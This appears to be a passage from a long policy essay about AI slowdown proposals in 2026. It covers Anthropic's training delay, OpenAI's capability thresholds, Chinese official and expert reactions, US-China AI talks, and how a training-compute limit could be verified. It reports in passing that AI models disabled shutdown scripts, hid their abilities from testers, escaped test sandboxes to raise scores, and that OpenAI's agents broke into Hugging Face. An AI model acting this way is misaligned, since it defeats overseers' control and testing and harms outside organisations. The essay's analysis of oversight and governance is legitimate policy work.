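The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) endorsed the essay within two days. According to the New Indian Express column, their endorsements committed them to nothing, because none of them named a rate of progress. That is slightly unfair to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who did commit his company to admitting independent evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

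President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he also described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. A plan for an industry self-regulatory body, a much weaker measure than a slowdown, had failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned Trump to oppose it. They argued that it would entrench the top three labs.

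On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and its reported terms don't limit how fast anyone may improve a model. Still, Amodei wrote that it recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. If all six companies took these steps, each would know more about whether its rivals were being careful, which is information OpenAI says it lacks.

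Embedded evaluators may see less than Amodei promised, though. According to thezvi, labs have let them in but not given them full access, partly to protect intellectual property. METR's early work at Anthropic was still useful. In November, after examining internal data and interviewing staff, its researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought much of the speedup came from AI's help. METR published this while Anthropic was calling for a slowdown, which suggests that it wasn't there only to make the company look good.

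### What Anthropic changed in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described both the steps Anthropic had taken and the law he wanted. The two are easy to confuse because they cover the same things.

| | What Anthropic does now | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Delays pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January | Officials can block training or deployment if safety hasn't kept up with capability |
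| Using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Waits 14 days after training ends, as an experiment | A wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large advance, which an agency can extend |
| Outside checks | Works with embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators, plus tests and audits by an agency or a body that it licenses |

Amodei would also require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model, before they use it internally, and before they sell it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says he also wants companies to report serious incidents publicly. Federal law would set minimum standards, and states could go further in most areas.

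Amodei said Anthropic wanted the six-week delay to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had caused it. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from model training, to safety and related work, and it is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

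A six-week delay offsets only a small part of the acceleration that METR measured. If Anthropic now advances at twice last year's speed but stops completely for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in the coming year as it did last year. The actual loss would be smaller because smaller research runs continue during the delay. Anthropic is going more slowly than it could, but probably still much faster than in 2025.

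The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement more directly. Without it, a new model could start helping to build its successor as soon as Anthropic finished training it, perhaps before anyone understood how it behaved. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. For two weeks Anthropic will use the new model only for work such as security and safety research, once it has judged the model safe to use internally. Its capabilities researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, in which case they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them.

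A wait of 60 to 90 days would matter much more. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If the law had covered both and Anthropic had finished training them equally far apart, Opus 5.5 would still have been in its waiting period when Fable 5.2 was ready. A lab that kept up this pace could never use its newest model to build the next one. But labs would have a reason to describe each new model as only a small advance, so a regulator would need its own way to measure capability.

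### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's statement of the same day proposed one such measure. Its first principle was that there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and that these limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Its second was that a lab should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours setting these thresholds using perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

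Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came *i*th, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Under OpenAI's proposal, a threshold would presumably be a score that no lab could go below until it had shown adequate safeguards.

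OpenAI gave no numbers for the thresholds. It said the test for passing the first one should focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It also published its perplexity scores over time, even though they are commercially sensitive.

A lab can calculate perplexity with little compute while a model is still in training, so a limit could take effect before anyone used the model. But scores depend on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so labs would need a common test that none of them had trained on. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A rule based mainly on perplexity could miss the kind of progress that worries Amodei most, so the other evaluations would matter.

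Amodei would give a public authority the power to stop a lab. OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether a lab had passed the test, or what would happen if a lab failed and carried on anyway. It also didn't mention China, although it said that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. It called on every frontier lab to put human control ahead of building superintelligence, so Chinese labs would presumably have to accept the standards too.

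### Who kept going

Google has shown little sign of slowing down, although Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September essay and the company signed the accord. According to Freedom Bunker, which largely reposts material from elsewhere, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, but there is no evidence that it delayed training in response.

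In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat, but he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The company whose AI chief endorsed pacing has no known delay.

Anthropic kept selling new models too. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before his second. These releases are consistent with his definition of pacing, but Anthropic's customers have seen little of the slowdown as a result. The exception is that Anthropic is withholding some newer models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse.

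America's lead over China is the lead of whichever American lab is ahead. If Anthropic stops for six weeks and Google doesn't, Chinese labs can gain on America by no more than the gap between Anthropic and Google. Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One lab's pause is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if they all slowed.

### Self-interest and the share listing

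Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. The political scientist David Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the listing. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interests can't be aligned, so nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

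Tech Trenches makes the best case that the delay was partly for show. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October. After the listing, the same delay became an example of responsible leadership. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay.

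The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real because, as the same blogger acknowledges, a company can face legal action for misleading investors in such a document. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to attract buyers, presenting the delay as an achievement before the listing would have made more sense than disclosing it as a risk. The jump in the share price is weak evidence of what investors think of pacing, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes that day and funds that track those indexes had to buy.

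Some critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that big labs can afford large legal teams and would write the rules for everyone else. The New Indian Express column cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Certificates for each level of capability could preserve the present ranking of labs. But the columnist also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which makes the company unlikely to capture its regulator.

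The suspicion applies much better to Amodei's proposed law than to the delay. A leading lab that slows down alone gives rivals a chance to overtake it, whereas a law that slows everyone could help it stay in front. The law may still be a good idea, since the dangers of recursive self-improvement are the same whoever profits from limiting it. But because Anthropic could benefit, it shouldn't set the thresholds.

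Independent evaluators only partly solve this problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank severely, while an evaluator invited by a lab has no such power behind it. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, complains that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would address Karpf's objection by letting officials block a model, but it would address Sacks's only if someone other than the labs chose and paid the evaluators.

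### Agreements between rivals

American labs can't simply agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when rivals agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A joint promise to train better models more slowly could look very much like an agreement to limit output. Labs would find it easier to defend common safety tests, which don't directly limit what anyone can sell.

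Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that labs can also discuss limits on the rate of progress. The September accord may have made labs more comfortable about meeting, but it is a poor substitute for a waiver. Even if a president discourages his own officials from suing, state governments and private companies can still bring competition cases.

Sacks argues that the two leading labs need no permission to slow down, and that liability for the harm their models cause already gives them a reason to be careful. He is right that each can lawfully slow by itself, as the pauses showed. But each lab fears losing ground if it slows alone, so competition law matters because it could restrict an agreement to slow together. Liability is also a weak restraint on the worst accidents, since courts award damages only afterwards and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Some executives argue that customers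 will abandon misaligned agents, but customers may stay when the harm falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A law avoids the competition problem because each lab would be obeying the government and wouldn't have to agree anything with its rivals.

### Does restraint hand China the lead?

Trump argued against slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Speaker Johnson thinks America would lose its edge under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter".

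This argument is a weak objection to anything the labs did in 2026. The pauses with an announced length lasted weeks, and at least one other American lab was usually still working at full speed. Even if every American lab had copied Anthropic's six-week delay and made no progress during it, they would have lost about a fifth of a lead of six to eight months.

Many safety rules would slow American labs even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that America's tenfold advantage in compute gave it a lead of one or two years, and that the effect of safety regulation was so small that it might be positive. That estimate of the lead was too high, given how close Chinese models have stayed. The argument still holds for audits and risk reports, but it doesn't cover deliberate slowdowns, which only work if they reduce speed.

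Bauschard asks what America would lose. A country might lead in models but not in robots, manufacturing or cyber defence, and a small advantage on benchmarks might not change what either side could do to the other. This is a good reply to the slogan that whoever wins AI wins, but a weaker one to Amodei, who fears a specific advantage in weapons such as drones. Amodei still needs to explain how a lead of a few months in models would produce that advantage.

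Trump hasn't put preserving America's lead above everything else either. He has been willing to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China and has held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation, partly because Beijing could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Amodei would do more on chips to slow China than Trump has done.

The objection is much stronger against a law that slowed every American lab for years. Such a law has become more likely, because Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders support legislation on AI (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go well beyond Amodei and ban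 superintelligent AI permanently. Trump could veto either a slowdown or a ban, and his most obvious reason would be the fear of losing to China.

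## How Beijing and Chinese researchers answered the calls to slow down

Chinese officials criticised Amodei's September essay within two days, but neither accepted nor refused a slowdown in the remarks that news agencies reported. State newspapers and the researchers they quoted were much harsher. In early December, senior Chinese advisers argued openly against slowing down, though one proposed a limit of his own.

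These responses are the most direct evidence of whether China would continue if American labs slowed down. The strength of that evidence depends on who responded and what they thought they were being offered.

### Who spoke for the government

The Foreign Ministry has the clearest authority, because its spokesman states government policy. When a reporter asked the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the essay on 14 September, he replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. His statement the next day, which ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes at length, was more constructive. Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", said that no single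 country or company could find effective solutions alone, and wanted the United Nations to take the main role. China gives up little by supporting a UN process, since it would probably take years and would not require any Chinese lab to change its plans in the meantime.

On the weekend Amodei's essay appeared, Xi Jinping was in New Delhi for a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. He proposed an initiative on open-source and inclusive AI there and promised that China would lead in building an open-source community for the group, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), published by China's Foreign Ministry. He had presumably planned this before the essay appeared, but it shows how differently the two sides were presenting themselves to other countries, with Xi promising access to AI while Amodei asked for restraint.

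Reports conflict about what the Commerce Ministry was responding to. Stan writes that the ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". According to KPBS, it was answering the joint advisory in which American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation. The ministry called those claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. KPBS's account is more plausible, because a ministry has more reason to answer an accusation from another government than an essay by a company's chief executive. If KPBS is right, we can learn almost nothing about pacing from the ministry's reply.

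Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, probably wrote his article on AI risks before Amodei's essay appeared. The article circulated online on 13 September, the day after the essay, but it also ran in a government magazine's eighth issue of 2026. It still matters because Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. He lists six risks: political propaganda, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, other countries' monopoly on technology, disruption of social order, and changes in warfare. He does not list AI escaping human control. He names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to Chinese infrastructure and wants more research on chips and algorithms.

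In the two-lab game, a player who fears a rival's AI more than AI itself scores racing high and being left behind very low. Chen's article is therefore the best official evidence that part of the Chinese state would want to keep up no matter what American labs did.

China Daily and Global Times have less authority. The state owns both newspapers, so their editorials show what the authorities are happy for foreigners to read, but the editorials do not commit the government to anything.

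### Held back, or left out?

The Chinese critics complained that a slowdown is meant to hold China back and that nobody invited China to help write the rules. Commentators often conflate the two complaints.

| Who | What they were answering | Holding China back | Leaving China out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Amodei's essay | Implied | Yes |
| Commerce Ministry | Probably the distillation advisory | Yes, but about American policy generally | No |
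| Chen Yixin | Probably written before the essay | Yes, about technology controls | No |
| China Daily editorial | The calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk | Yes | Yes |
| Global Times editorial | Amodei's essay | Yes | Yes |

Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, China Daily argued that Americans were now extending restrictions to software because limits on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models.

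Amodei's own words supported his Chinese critics. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which reprints a Global Times article, quotes his claim that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation and also wants to slow it down. The complaint is accurate about the essay's proposals on chips but less fair to those on pacing, which would restrain American labs first and Chinese labs only if Beijing later agreed.

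Some critics thought the motive was money. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei. Liu argued that an AI company becomes more valuable if people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, because they then see the company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

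Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cited Anthropic's spending as a sign of hypocrisy, listing a $35 billion deal for computing power with Lambda, a $45 billion one with Nscale and more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years. Such deals are weak evidence that the company did not mean to slow down, because it also needs chips to serve its customers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, made a claim that is easier to check when he told Global Times on 16 September that "no company will actually slow down". Within ten days OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, and in November Anthropic delayed its next one. In Ma's defence, Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout.

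China Daily objected to China's exclusion, comparing the American executives' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The Global Times editorial claimed that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Amodei did want China's cooperation, but as the last step, so China would join an arrangement that others had designed.

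Americans could answer the complaint about exclusion by inviting China to help draft the rules, but to answer the complaint about containment they would have to give up chip controls, or at least offer to bargain over them. The wish for an invitation is also a mild sign of interest, although governments sometimes join a body to obstruct it. China Daily ended its editorial by saying the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

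Neither remedy would satisfy critics who think a pause is unworkable. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examined Anthropic's earlier call for a conditional pause. It argued that labs could train models covertly in private data centres, that AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and that thousands of start-ups and academic labs would remain outside any agreement. The last argument is the weakest, because very few of those start-ups and labs could afford to train a frontier model. But covert training and slow diplomacy would remain problems even if Washington dropped every chip control.

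### The framework of 14 September

On the day of Guo's first reply, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which sets China's cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee drafted the framework with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Earlier versions had come out in September 2024 and September 2025, and this one came out at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, so it wasn't a reply to Amodei.

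The committee's warnings have become more urgent each year. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the first two versions. In 2024 the committee would not rule out that some future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. According to the 2026 preface, AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and people need to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will escape human control. This is close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down.

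The framework also gives examples, including models that disabled shutdown scripts, models that hid their abilities from testers, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example sounds like the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, though the framework doesn't name any company.

The committee nevertheless does not conclude that AI should slow down, and its five principles include no request that developers do so. It gives development and security equal weight, but calls promoting AI innovation the first priority (第一要务). Under its principles, regulators should leave room for mistakes in new technology, and act promptly when AI endangers the public, national security or human survival. The committee does call for research into agreed rules for catastrophic risks, which any international agreement on AI safety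 would need.

The framework has separate safety guidelines for model developers, application developers, application operators, and users. It also has appendices on grading risks and managing AI agents. The committee presents the framework as guidance, which is not binding by itself, and hopes it will build a "practical consensus".

In May China's cyberspace regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' misbehaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. It still has no general AI law, but Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

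These measures cover how agents behave, so a lab could fully comply with the May policy and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Anthropic wants independent evaluators inside AI labs, but China has not proposed this for its own. Chinese regulators rely instead on security assessments, state-backed standards and outside testing. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. The framework's treatment of recursive self-improvement supports his view.

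The framework also lists export controls as a safety risk because, it says, certain countries use them to cut off the supply of chips and software. American negotiators who wanted to discuss only safety would therefore find chip controls in Beijing's own technical safety document. The committee is more self-critical about open models, admitting that users can remove the models' safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy, but it also criticises closed models for being hard to audit.

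### The forum in Hong Kong

Gao Wen's remark that "Development is paramount", made at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, may have been closer to a stock phrase than to the flat refusal it sounds like. Chinese leaders have called development the Party's first priority for more than twenty years, and the September framework uses the same Chinese words about AI innovation. According to Kanchwala, Gao argued that regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. But he would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

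This only partly overlaps with Amodei's plan. Amodei wants labs to wait before they use a new model to build its successor. Gao's rule would probably not restrict a model that did that work extremely well while pursuing exactly the goals its developers gave it. His phrase about design limits might cover more, but only if somebody defined those limits for a general-purpose model, which developers design to do almost anything.

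Xue Lan, the dean of Xiao's institute at Tsinghua and the discussion's moderator, warned that even the developers of the best models might not foresee when a model will exceed its limits. If a lab finds out only afterwards that a system can rewrite its own goals, Gao's proposed rule against such systems comes too late. Regulators would have to test models as they approached the limit and hold back any that looked close, so even Gao's narrow restriction would involve some delay.

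*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) describes Xue as an adviser to the State Council and one of seven members of a national committee on AI governance. In March 2024 he attended a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists drafted a statement on red lines for AI. One red line was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, also attended. So some influential Chinese experts were discussing a limit on self-improvement two and a half years before Amodei's essay.

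Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to who was asking for the slowdown. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. However, the labs say market competition prevents them from slowing down. Gong also compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison helps Amodei more than Gong seems to have intended, because a regulator must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, however much airlines want it.

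Gong agreed with Amodei on one practical measure, mandatory reporting of AI incidents. He also wanted Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Three Chinese companies have agreed, on paper, to stop developing a model in some circumstances, as have some American ones. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

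The signatories were also supposed to publish their thresholds by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks by then, but Z.ai had not. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments through an industry alliance. The alliance's commitments mainly cover testing, safety teams and openness about models.

Test results suggest that the promises have had limited effect on the models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both complied with government testers' requests to work on exploits, and K3 also got round the British institute's testing sandbox in August, according to The Standard.

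American companies have made more detailed promises and have not always kept them. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. American models also broke into real organisations, which no Chinese model is publicly known to have done. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work, but there is no public sign that a leading Chinese lab has paused training for safety reasons. Chinese labs may have had fewer accidents because their models are less capable, or they may have disclosed fewer.

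The companies have shown little sign of wanting to slow down. Yang Zhilin's remarks at AGI-Next suggested that he does not want to, and the DeepSeek engineer who rejected pacing was presumably speaking for himself.

### What a refusal would prove

Some Americans take the Chinese reaction as proof that China would keep racing. China may instead have been rejecting a particular offer that came with tighter chip controls, in which case its answer is weak evidence of how it would respond to a reciprocal one.

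If China rejected Amodei's September package, that would be only weak evidence that it is determined to race, because the package would leave it with fewer chips and further behind. Suppose that before hearing any reply, we think it equally likely that China would race whatever happened and that it would match a fair offer. It would certainly reject the package if it were determined to race, but it would probably also do so if it were willing to match a fair offer, say nine times out of ten. A rejection would then raise the probability that China is determined to race from 50% to only 1/(1 + 0.9), or roughly 53%.

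If America instead offered equal limits and relaxed its chip controls, a willing China might refuse only one time in five. After a refusal, the probability that China is unwilling would then rise to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%. These numbers are invented, but their exact values don't change the conclusion that we learn little from a refusal when almost anyone in China's position would have refused.

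This alternative is much more convincing for the September replies. The newspapers complained mainly about containment and exclusion, and Guo did not say that China would refuse to slow down. It is less convincing for the Hong Kong panel. The panellists were answering both Amodei's November essay, which again supported chip controls, and OpenAI's statement of the same day, which did not mention China. Gao's view that development comes first and Gong's preference for the market would apply just as much to a reciprocal offer. Gao and Gong advise the government but do not decide its policy, so their remarks are only modest evidence that Beijing would be reluctant to accept a general slowdown.

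Even if America dropped its chip controls, Beijing would have another reason to be reluctant, because China would stay behind for longer if both countries slowed by the same proportion. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm in second place starts pacing only once it has caught up. Beijing might therefore prefer a limit on model capabilities, like OpenAI's thresholds, to a limit on speed. Chinese labs could then keep advancing until they reached the same limit as everyone else, which would also make this approach less appealing to Washington.

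## What the US and Chinese governments have agreed, and what could be checked

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. By early December their governments had agreed to talk about it regularly and to warn each other of AI incidents, but they had agreed to nothing that required any lab to train models more slowly. Such a requirement would also be much harder to check than anything they have discussed in public.

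### Three summits

The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the White House's statement, so both governments put the agreement in writing.

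Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes nothing from the ministry about a protocol or non-state actors. The White House's written account, *Fact Sheet* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there had been no discussion of chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

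On 20 September, just before Xi arrived in Washington for the summit, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line". Bessent said the two sides next wanted to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for any state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

Both governments published what they had agreed. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words, as quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but it wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. It said that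 Xi had agreed to the name. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Trump then said that America is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said he would rather not open up America's AI to China, because America leads by at least a year and perhaps two. The lead is six to eight months on the best tests. Two days later Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry said China was willing to keep talking to America, but again said the UN should have the main role, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

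Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. According to the Chinese account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He may have had weapons in mind, but the account doesn't mention them.

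Bessent's description leaves the promise unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. If the promise covers only major operations, a drone could choose its own targets in a small one. The 2024 nuclear promise is firmer because it covers one clearly defined decision and both governments wrote it down.

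Trump claimed more than Bessent did. He announced "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). But at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would seem to include rules written jointly with China.

| Summit | Both governments confirmed | Only the US announced |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors |
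| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Xi's agreement to the name "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | A general wish to cooperate on AI safety | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" |

The leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, so they will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.

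### Have the talks started?

China's September text called the November meeting the "next exchange", which suggests Beijing counted the talks between Bessent and He as the first. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

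There is no public sign that this happened. Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 3 December that the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Officials might have met without announcing it, although governments usually publicise talks that go well.

A missed date doesn't mean the dialogue has been abandoned. Trump and Xi created a Board of Trade in May, but it didn't hold its first meeting, by video, until 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board took six months to meet even though it deals with relatively easy subjects such as farm goods. American labs released several new generations of models in that time.

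The incident channel also lacks basic rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or how either side should respond to an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The channel exists to prevent that mistake. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese ministry, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to find out within hours that nobody had ordered the break-in.

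### What a limit on pace would have to measure

Nobody can inspect "pace" directly, so an agreement would have to limit something that inspectors can measure. The obvious candidate is the computation that goes into training a model:

computation = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If it achieves 40% of that, a run at the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A lab with 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days, and one with 10,000 in just under ten months. With 750 chips, roughly the limit in America's new rule on remote access, the run would take more than ten years. Inspectors can therefore ignore very small sites, unless someone cheats by linking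 many of them together.

Inspectors also don't have to catch every cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, each gets 3 if both pace and 1 if both race, and a lab that races alone gets 4. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *q*, and its rival then races too. Cheating gets the lab 4(1 − *q*) + *q* on average, which is less than the 3 it would get by pacing whenever *q* is above one third. But if racing alone were worth 10, because the winner could dominate the loser, *q* would have to be above 78%. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive therefore need much better verification than people who expect it to be merely profitable. They also need faster verification, because catching a cheat doesn't help once its lead is permanent.

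### Counting and locating chips

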